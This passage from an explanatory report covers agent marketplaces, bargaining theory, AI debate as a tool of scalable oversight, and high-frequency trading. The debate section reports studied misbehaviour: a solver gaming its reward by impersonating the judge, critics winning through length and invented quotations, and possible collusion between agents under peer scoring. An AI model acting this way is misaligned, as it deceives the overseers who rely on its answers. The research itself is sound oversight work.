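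The second part, Withhold, works after the agent has chosen websites but before they respond. The platform removes a website that has changed its original profile if the agent has chosen it for at least two comparable requests and no answer to those requests has cited it. The platform can then fill one empty place with the next website on the agent's list that has contributed to a past answer. For a request about how fjords form, the platform removed the dictionary site WordHippo, which had returned documents for four similar requests without being cited. ScienceDirect took its place and supplied a useful document. The removal applies only to the current request, so the website can still compete for others.

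| Rules over 60 days | Quality of choices | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| No site rewrites its profile | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Ten sites rewrite | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| Ten sites rewrite, with Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14 |
| Ten sites rewrite, with Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 |
| Ten sites rewrite, with both | 52.80 | 7.34 |

With both parts, the agent made better choices than it had before anyone rewrote a profile, and the ten sites kept about 90% of their extra exposure. Withhold alone achieves little because it can remove a bad choice but gives the agent no evidence about what would be better.

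The sites also became more honest. By the end, the share of profile claims not backed by past delivery was 43.8% lower than without the remedy. To test whether this mattered, Guo and colleagues gave the user's agent only the profiles, without the notes or removals. It chose better from the profiles written under the remedy, by 2.47 points. The sites had the same instructions and still sought exposure, but under the remedy, claims backed by past delivery brought them more of it.

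A simple reputation score worked much less well than Delivery-Evidence Credit. In a 30-day comparison, ranking websites by how often answers had used their documents lowered the quality of choices from 51.01 to 41.95. Quality was 49.17 when the ranking counted only related requests, and 53.27 with Delivery-Evidence Credit. A single score hides the fact that a website can be excellent for news but useless for word definitions.

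### How far the result carries

Users would hardly notice the improvement. Another AI model graded the final answers, and their average correctness score rose by less than half a percent, from 4.554 to 4.571.

The measure of quality also depends on a model, GPT-4o, which graded the relevance of documents from 0 to 3. A human who independently graded 96 of them gave the same grade for 56, and nearly all the disagreements were by one step, so the grades are reasonable but rough. DeepSeek V4-Flash played every agent in the main experiment. When a small Qwen model played them instead, rewriting didn't lower the quality of choices, although the remedy still raised it by 2 points.

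Only ten websites adapt, all on the sellers' side of the market. When thirty sites rewrote, the remedy raised quality by 3.34 points but cut the sites' exposure from 12.29 to 9.38. Real users' agents would also learn, and might come to distrust exaggerated profiles even without a platform's help.

A citation doesn't prove that a document helped anyone, and a website could earn credit by learning to write documents that AI models tend to cite. Guo and colleagues tested a version in which sites could rewrite some of their documents as well as their profiles, and the remedy still raised quality, from 50.94 to 51.97. New websites may also be at a disadvantage because they have no record of deliveries, but the simulation doesn't test this, since it has the same 100 sites throughout.

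### Proposed institutions for agent markets

WildRegistry assumes that the platform can identify each website and keep a record of what it has done. In an open market, someone has to build institutions that make this possible. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) propose several such institutions.

The most basic requirement is identity. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is partly a legal invention. The ancient Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames to tax people, and a modern company has to register before it can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each agent a lasting digital identifier that works on every platform.

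An identifier also allows an agent to build a reputation. A marketplace could sign a digital certificate stating that a seller's agent had completed its sales, and a later buyer could verify the signature and decide whether to trust that marketplace. Regulators could revoke the certificates of agents that cheat. Hadfield and Koh warn that longer records aren't always better. A permanent blacklist might exclude an agent for one accident, and buyers might all choose the same few agents with long good records.

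Tomašev and colleagues also worry that people with better agents will get better deals. They propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would spend at auctions for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed that a division is fair if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. A more capable agent may still get more from the same budget by bidding more cleverly. A second-price auction for a single item would reduce that advantage, because an agent's best bid is what the item is worth to its user, but people without agents would still be left out.

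A separate currency could also limit the links between agent markets and the human economy, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. Sealing agents off completely would make them useless, because people want them to book real hotels and buy real goods. Tomašev and colleagues add that no single company or government controls how open the boundary is, so companies and governments would have to cooperate to limit that openness.

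Finally, someone has to be legally responsible for what an agent does. Hadfield and Koh describe two options. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company responsible for all its actions. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee, and the owner of an agent told to "go make $1 million" may not foresee much of what it does. Alternatively, the law could treat an agent as a legal person, as it does a company. The agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize. An agent with few assets would be judgment-proof, like the AI developer whose possible harms exceed its wealth.

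Researchers have tested only parts of this programme. WildRegistry provides evidence for keeping detailed records of past delivery and for being wary of simple scores, while *Institutional AI* provides evidence for enforced penalties. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which agents bid against each other with a self-contained currency, and the results were promising if the agents could plan ahead. Registration, equal budgets for whole populations, controlled boundaries and legal responsibility remain proposals. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots on small problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid.

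### What no trading rule can guarantee

Even a well-run market of identified agents can't achieve every goal at once. Suppose one agent wants to buy a used delivery robot for a user who values it at $80, and another is selling it for an owner who values it at $50. A sale would create a gain of $30, but neither agent knows the other's figure. The platform asks each agent for its figure, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both are honest, the price is $65 and each side gains $15.

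If the buyer says $60 instead, the price falls to $55 and the buyer gains $25. If the seller says $70 while the buyer is honest, the price rises to $75 and the seller gains $25. But if both exaggerate this way, the seller's figure is higher than the buyer's, so there is no sale and they lose the whole $30.

The platform could borrow the idea behind the second-price auction. The buyer would pay the figure the seller stated, and the seller would receive the figure the buyer stated. Neither could improve its price by lying, so honesty would be best for both. But if the buyer stated $80 and the seller stated $50, the buyer would pay $50, the seller would receive $80, and the platform would have to supply the missing $30.

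Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule completely solves this problem. As Ghoroghi explains, when a buyer and a seller have private information, no mechanism can guarantee at once that every worthwhile trade happens, that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and that no outside subsidy is needed. The theorem applies when it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the robot was worth more than $65 to any buyer and less than that to any seller, a fixed price of $65 would work.

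The loss can be modest. If the robot's value to each side is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the midpoint rule has an equilibrium in which a sale happens only when the robot is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. The two sides still get about 84% of the total possible gain. To get the rest, a platform has to subsidise trades or make some agents trade at an expected loss.

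AI agents could make bargaining failures more common. Hadfield and Koh note that a negotiator who is less eager to agree often gets a better deal, and that an agent's owner can choose how eager it is. If the buyer and seller in the robot trade both tell their agents to refuse any gain below $20, no price will satisfy both, because there is only $30 to share. Each instruction might have worked against a more flexible opponent. Hadfield and Koh warn that competition to build tougher negotiators could become a race to the bottom.

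### False names and powerful platforms

Most of these institutions fail if one person can pose as many people. If every user gets 100 units of currency, someone posing as ten users gets 1,000. A seller in a second-price auction could bid under a false name to push up the price, and an agent could escape a penalty by returning under a new name.

The Withhold rule has a similar weakness because it applies only to websites that have changed their original profiles. A website could learn which claims win requests, then register again under another name with those claims already in its profile. The new site would have a clean record and an unchanged profile, so the platform couldn't withhold anything from it.

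Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a real and unique person is behind an account. The service BrightID does this by checking a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the person's iris. Either could make false identities harder to obtain, but neither stops people from selling the use of their real identities.

The platform's owner can cheat too. An auctioneer who can read the sealed bids could see A's bid of $100, invent a rival bid of $99 and make A pay $99 instead of $80. A search platform that decides what counts as delivery could favour its own websites or those that buy its advertising. The platform in WildRegistry has no such interests, so the experiment shows what the rules can do when their author wants them to work.

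Public rules and a tamper-evident log, like those in *Institutional AI*, would help outsiders check whether a platform follows its own rules, but they wouldn't make the rules fair. Tomašev and colleagues want open standards so that agents can work across platforms, which would make it easier to leave one that treats them badly. But Delivery-Evidence Credit depends on records that belong to the platform that collected them. A new platform would start without these records and make worse choices at first, so an established one could treat its users rather badly before they had reason to leave.

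## Setting AI systems against each other to get correct answers

The market rules in the last section work best when someone can eventually tell which answers were good, but often nobody can. A manager who doesn't program can't tell whether 5,000 lines of AI-written code contain a serious bug, and a developer that trains a model on its staff's ratings has the same problem once the model knows more than the staff. One proposed solution is to reward a second AI system for exposing the first one's mistakes.

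A contest between AI systems can be zero-sum for them but positive-sum overall, because the person judging it also gets an answer. If a right answer is worth $100 more than a wrong one, and the contest raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75%, the judge gains $15 on average, minus the cost of computing. The judge loses if the contest makes them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### How debate works

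The best-known version is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know much less than either model, then picks the winner. The models train by playing this game many times, and each earns reward only by winning. After training, a user can ask one model for an answer without holding a debate, because the model has learned to give answers that survive a challenge.

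The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose a model called Alice says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. A second model, Bob, picks the half where the count is wrong, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

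| Range in dispute | Alice's claims | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 primes up to 8, then 3 more | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 prime up to 12, then 2 more | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 prime up to 14, then 1 more | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 15 is prime and 16 isn't | 15 |

The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. The judge only had to check some addition and a single number. Twenty splits would be enough for the first million numbers. If Alice had said 6 and split the range honestly, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

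If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real people and models.

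### Experiments up to 2024

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

Later studies used questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate did better with both human and model judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives one reason, citing 2024 results in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. However, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in that research believed the consultant about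 90% of the time, so consultancy was easy to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more skilled.

The debaters in these studies could quote the hidden story, just as the earlier agents could reveal real pixels. When judges could read the story themselves, debate had less of an advantage, so some of its benefit came from passing on evidence rather than helping the judge reason. Gains were smaller in a broader 2024 study by Kenton and others, in which weak models judged stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic.

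### What newer experiments found

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison group, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The researchers scored the judges out of 100 on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions.

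The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on debate.

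A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable benefit. So debate seems to have helped in these tasks by providing a second opinion, rather than by narrowing a dispute step by step as in the prime-counting example.

Debate may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise the solutions. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

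Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by adding text that impersonated it, a form of reward hacking. About 30% of the way through training, it was doing this around 90% of the time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave a peak of 77.3%. The peak was only slightly higher with a critic than without one, but the stability is valuable because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

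The evidence on human judges is encouraging but weaker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debating it, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

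Guessing would get 50% right, so a debate that merely left people unsure would have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The two groups also started from different levels, which makes them harder to compare. When people answered a related question instead of the one debated, the improvement wasn't significant.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Debate may not be the best format for a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

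### Arguments too long for either side to check

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Sometimes a debater can tell that an argument is false but can't find the mistake.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Bob can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, the judge sees a true claim and Alice seems to be right. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

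*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what each side has to do. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains an amount equal to Bob's error if she is right and loses that amount if she is wrong.

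Suppose exactly one of a claim's ten parts is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob rejects the claim and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so she breaks even on average. She can profit only if she has information about the parts that is missing from Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that leave Alice almost no such advantage, without needing much more computing power than she has.

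But Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If an argument needs all ten of its steps to hold, a 1% doubt about each step can become a 10% doubt about the conclusion. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A 1% doubt about each study then creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion, however many studies there are.

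Alice also has to know the answer to every part she uses, people have to judge the smallest parts correctly, and training has to reach an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to Alice's strategy. The computing power the proof allows Bob grows roughly eightfold with each extra part in a step, so each step must have few parts. If a true claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it, which is safer than accepting a false claim but makes the method less useful. The result is a theorem, which its authors corrected in July 2026 after finding an error in the original. It doesn't show that real models would learn to play this way.

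### Cancelling biases the designer doesn't know

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) make each agent's reward depend on what the other agent does, rather than having a judge pick a winner.

Suppose two agents value a house worth $300,000. One prefers an answer $10,000 too high and the other prefers one $10,000 too low. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance, in thousands of dollars, between its answer and the one it prefers. With no other incentive, they answer $310,000 and $290,000. The user knows only that the biases are equal and opposite, not how large they are, which agent prefers the high answer, or what the house is worth.

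The user now charges each agent 4.5 times the square of the gap between the two valuations. In the only equilibrium, the agents say $301,000 and $299,000, because their opposing preferences balance only around the true value. They can't both settle on $305,000, because the agent that prefers $290,000 would be much further from its preferred figure than the other agent would be from its own, and would gain by going lower.

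More generally, let $\theta$ be the true value and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the biases. With the right rewards, the agents choose

$$a_1 = \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}(b_2 - b_1), \qquad a_2 = \theta + \frac{\eta}{2}(b_2 - b_1).$$

The designer chooses $\eta$, which is 0.1 in the example, and can bring both answers arbitrarily close to the truth by making $\eta$ smaller.

A penalty for disagreement isn't enough when the biases are unequal. If one agent is biased $10,000 too high and the other $20,000 too low, equal penalties would centre their answers on $295,000. If the designer knows that the second bias is always twice as large as the first and in the opposite direction, they can correct this by penalising the second agent slightly more than twice as heavily.

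The designer needs to know exactly how the two agents' biases are related, though not what they are, and the biases have to point in opposite directions. Both agents also have to know the true value and be able to work out each other's bias. If the two biases can vary independently, these rewards no longer bring the answers arbitrarily close to the truth. Bergemann and colleagues leave that case open, and they haven't tested the method on real models.

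### Scoring reports against each other

Bergemann and colleagues also show how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them, by scoring an agent on how well its report predicts the other agent's.

Their numerical example can describe two agents reviewing a program. Half the time, the program is sound and neither agent finds a flaw. The other half of the time, exactly one agent finds a flaw. The user wants to release only sound programs, but both agents prefer to release every program.

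An agent that finds a flaw knows the other agent hasn't found one. An agent that finds nothing should think it two thirds likely that the other found nothing either. Each agent's report implies a probability for each report the other could make. The agent's score is $2p$ minus the sum of the squares of these probabilities, where $p$ is the probability for the report the other agent actually makes.

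| Agent's report | Other reports no flaw | Other reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found a flaw scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. An agent that found nothing scores 5/9 on average by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a flaw. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases. The reward also subtracts whatever an agent would gain from the release, and an agent that disobeys the final decision faces an unlimited penalty.

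With large enough rewards, the method can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of. But the designer has to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and different types have to hold different beliefs. Rewards also have to be free and unlimited, which is more plausible for a model in training than for a person, because a training reward is only a number. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and others (2026) in which a related scoring method recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when they were trained to deceive.

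### Could the systems collude?

Debaters can't both gain by colluding, as sellers in a cartel can, because one wins only if the other loses. Irving and colleagues add that repeating the debate doesn't change this, because in a zero-sum game a player does at least as well by treating each debate separately.

That answer assumes the models care only about winning. If both also wanted a dangerous program approved, the debate would no longer be zero-sum for them. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. Training overrode the solver's instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in an ordinary debate, although the judge made worse decisions. They haven't tested models that learned to mislead during earlier training, which may be harder to correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI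 Debate* (2026) raises the separate concern that debaters who follow the rules honestly can still reveal information they shouldn't in the transcript.

Peer scoring is more vulnerable to collusion because it isn't zero-sum. In the software example, honest agents score an average of 0.67. If both agree to always report no flaw, each scores 0.78 and the user releases every faulty program. Either agent could raise its score to 1 by reporting a flaw, so the agreement wouldn't hold in a single review between strangers. It might last if the same pair did many reviews, as price-fixing did between the pricing programs described earlier. Changing the pairs or erasing the agents' memories would make collusion harder to sustain.

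### What if both make the same mistakes?

In the experiments by Elasky, Kenton, Carro and their colleagues, one model played both sides. A critic that is a copy of the solver may miss the same errors the solver does. If a solver is wrong 20% of the time and its critic catches 70% of those errors, 6% of all answers are wrong and unchallenged. If the critic can never detect half of the errors and catches 70% of the rest, that figure rises to 13%.

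Copies can still catch some of each other's errors, because finding a mistake in a finished answer is often easier than avoiding it. Several of these experiments found benefits. Using models from different developers might expose more errors, though models trained on similar text could still make many of the same ones. A debate can't expose an error that neither side can recognise. Coupled rewards have the same limit. If both agents in the house example estimated $10,000 too high, they would both answer $310,000 and receive no penalty.

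### What if the better talker wins?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

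The experiment may overstate the danger. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick. But training would give debaters many chances to find tricks that work. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution.

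Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length, but left less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

Several judges may also be harder to fool than one. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs.

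## Algorithmic trading: speed races and batch auctions

Machines have competed with each other on stock exchanges for longer than in almost any other market. People still handled most financial trades in the 1990s, but computers now do. The fastest computers belong to high-frequency trading firms, which can send or cancel an order within millionths of a second.

Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) write in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* that electronic trading has, on the whole, made buying and selling measurably cheaper for investors. Much of the cost of a trade comes from the spread, the gap between the lowest price a seller is asking for a share and the highest price a buyer is offering. In the London trades studied in the paper, the spread cost investors just over 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about £3 on a £10,000 order.

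Most of the fall in investors' costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Around 2011 firms still measured their speed in milliseconds, but they now measure it in microseconds and even nanoseconds. So investors had most of the benefit before trading got anywhere near its present speed.

### Picking off an outdated offer

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the speed race on the way exchanges process orders. Most exchanges keep a continuous list of offers to buy and sell, and handle messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Firms called market makers keep offers on the list so that investors can trade at once, and earn the spread in return.

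When news changes what a share is worth, a market maker's offer is out of date until the market maker cancels it. Often the news is just a price change in another market. Sixteen American exchanges trade the same stocks, for example, so a price jump on one makes offers on the other fifteen outdated. Every firm with good equipment sees the change at practically the same moment, and they race to trade at the old price. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

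Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01, and news raises their value to £10.05. Four other firms try to buy them while the market maker tries to cancel the offer. If a buyer gets there first, it makes 4p a share, or £40, at the market maker's expense. If all five firms are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time in only one race in five on average, so it expects to lose £32 per race. If it sells 8,000 shares to ordinary investors between races, it has to charge them an extra 0.4p a share to break even.

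Each of the four buyers expects to make £8. A buyer a few microseconds faster than everyone else would make £40 every time, so the extra speed is worth up to £32 a race. Once the others buy the same equipment, each expects to make £8 again, minus the cost of the equipment. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop space near exchanges to gain this kind of advantage. Investors don't benefit from the spending, since it hardly matters to them whether a price adjusts a few microseconds sooner. The race continues even when everyone is equally fast, because the exchange still has to process one message first.

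Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Arriving early within the interval gives an order no priority.

If the same news arrives halfway through an interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel, so a rival's 10-microsecond advantage doesn't matter. If it still fails to cancel, the four buyers compete in the same auction. They outbid each other until the price reaches £10.05, because any lower price would leave a profit, and the market maker sells the shares for what they are worth. A 10-microsecond head start helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of it.

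The auction removes the prize for being first, so it meets the third of the four conditions. Firms can still use algorithms and profit from working out something that others haven't.

### What the London messages show

For years nobody could measure how common these races were, because an order that arrives too late never changes the list of offers and so leaves no trace in the usual market data. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, instead used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which the regulator required the exchange to hand over. The data contain all messages about the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015. There are about 2.2 billion of them, including the replies to traders whose orders arrived too late.

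They counted a race when at least two traders tried to accept or cancel the same offers at nearly the same moment, with at least one success and one failure. At least one of the traders had to be trying to trade. The time window varied with how quickly a trader could have reacted to the first message, and averaged about 200 microseconds.

Traders raced over the shares of a typical company in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest, 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did 80% of the picking off but had made only 42% of the offers that were picked off, so on balance they profited at everyone else's expense.

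The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of them. But races made up about a fifth of all trading, and together they were worth an estimated £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, or about 50p of the £3 it costs to trade a £10,000 order.

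The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and the waste is whatever part of it firms spend on getting faster. The rest is mostly a transfer from investors and slower firms to faster ones. In the 2015 model, firms spend the whole prize on speed. Real firms presumably keep some as profit, but nobody has measured how much. Electronic trading can therefore be positive-sum compared with the old trading floors even though the speed race within it is negative-sum.

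### How big is the problem?

The London data are strong evidence that latency arbitrage is widespread, although the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders has called this "a myth". The estimated cost depends heavily on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race.

| Time window for a race | Share of trading in races | Saving on the cost of trading | Yearly prize worldwide, 2018 |
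|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| About 200 microseconds on average (main estimate) | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

A short window misses races between firms with unequal equipment, while a long one may include traders who weren't reacting to the same news. The worldwide figures are also based on the big assumption that other stock markets resemble London's in 2015, even though American trading is split among many more exchanges. On the other hand, they leave out futures, currencies and government bonds, where similar races happen.

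Aquilina and colleagues accept that the cost is too small to matter to a household saving for retirement. It matters more to a pension fund that trades billions of pounds' worth of shares.

### Why exchanges keep the race going

If batch auctions would save investors money, an exchange that introduced them should attract a lot of business. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, agree, at least for the United States, where any exchange can trade any stock and orders move easily to whichever has the best price. They argue that the large exchanges haven't introduced batch auctions because they make their money from the speed race.

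American exchanges compete so hard for trades that the average fee is about a hundredth of a cent per share. But only the exchange itself can rent out space next to its computers or sell the fastest feed of its prices, so it can charge a good deal for speed. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in 2015. If that amount grew 10% a year, it would be $1.3 to $1.5 billion in 2022.

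An exchange that switched to batch auctions would give up this income, and its rivals could copy it. Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed, and would earn $500 million a year as the only one with batch auctions. If its rivals copy it after six months, competition pushes trading fees back to almost nothing, and there is no speed left to sell. The exchange has made $250 million from switching, which is what it would have earned in two and a half years by doing nothing. After that it is worse off every year. (The figures are invented, but the model has the same structure.)

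This is a prisoner's dilemma among the exchanges, in which cooperating means letting the speed race continue. They can do so without an agreement, just as the pricing programs described earlier reached high prices without one, because each exchange can see that its rivals would copy a switch to batch auctions. The investors who pay for the race have little reason to organise, since each loses about half a basis point per trade, while a few trading firms and exchanges share billions.

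A new exchange has no speed income to lose, but starting one is expensive. IEX, an American exchange, is thought to have raised over $100 million before regulators approved it in 2016. Budish and colleagues suggest that a regulator could lower the cost of approval or temporarily forbid rivals from copying the design. They roughly calculate that one or two years of protection might be enough. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission invited proposals along these lines for rarely traded stocks, and mentioned batch auctions as one possibility.

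Eric Budish co-wrote the original proposal, the London study and this account of why exchanges resist. That overlap makes evidence from actual redesigns more valuable, though it doesn't make any of the three wrong.

### Deliberate delays

A smaller change is to delay orders that would trade against an existing offer, but not cancellations. In the earlier example, the market maker could then withdraw its £10.01 offer before any of the four buyers reached it, without having to be the fastest. The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had very little market share and sold little high-speed access, proposed such a delay in 2017. Larger exchanges opposed it. The New York Stock Exchange's owner then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

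IEX and Cboe's BYX exchange have introduced designs that prevent some kinds of latency arbitrage but not others. Budish and colleagues compare this to a known strategy in which a newcomer stays small enough that larger rivals don't bother to fight it.

### Taiwan goes the other way

Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions until 23 March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading. From 2014 it had matched orders every five seconds, and by its own account it was the only major market to do so throughout normal trading (Taipei Times, 2020). The exchange gives greater efficiency and transparency as its reasons for the change, and adds that traders could now use more types of order (Taiwan Stock Exchange, *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market*, 2024).

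Researchers disagree about whether investors gained. *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by Citadel Securities, a market maker with a commercial interest in how exchanges work, uses Hong Kong as a comparison and reports that spreads narrowed, prices became steadier and trading volume rose. The March 2021 version of *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, by Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that traders who offered to buy or sell shares lost more to faster or better-informed traders, which made trading more expensive. The November version still found the larger losses, but reported that savings on other trading costs partly offset them, and concluded that designing a market is "an intricate balancing act".

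The effects of the switch are hard to separate from those of the Covid-19 pandemic, because the exchange switched in the pandemic's first weeks, after Taiwanese shares had lost $340 billion of their value in a fortnight. The rise in volume is also inconclusive, since Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably caused it. Taiwan's five-second interval was fifty times as long as the one Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested, so its experience is only a rough guide to what auctions every tenth of a second would do.

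Taiwan, the one large market to use batch auctions all day, gave them up, which is still awkward for their supporters. The theory that exchanges are protecting their income from selling faster access was based on American exchanges competing for the same trades, so it may not explain Taiwan's decision. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* argues that such auctions could make stock market crashes less severe, but notes that they "have not caught on" and calls for carefully designed experiments to find out what academics may be missing.

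### Auctions alongside continuous trading

Batch auctions may not suit investors who want to trade immediately, even at a slightly worse price. European data hint at this preference. Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) reports that continuous trading on public order books rose from 34.9% of share trading to 37.7% in early 2026, and attributes the rise to investors wanting speed and certainty in a volatile market.

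Over the longer run, though, European investors have been moving towards auctions by choice. Periodic auctions, which exchanges hold during the day alongside continuous trading, accounted for 7.9% of share trading in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier. Their share of on-exchange trading was 10.6% in May, compared with 50.1% for continuous order books, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). The growth is substantial, although Cboe runs about four fifths of these auctions and so has an interest in presenting them as a success.

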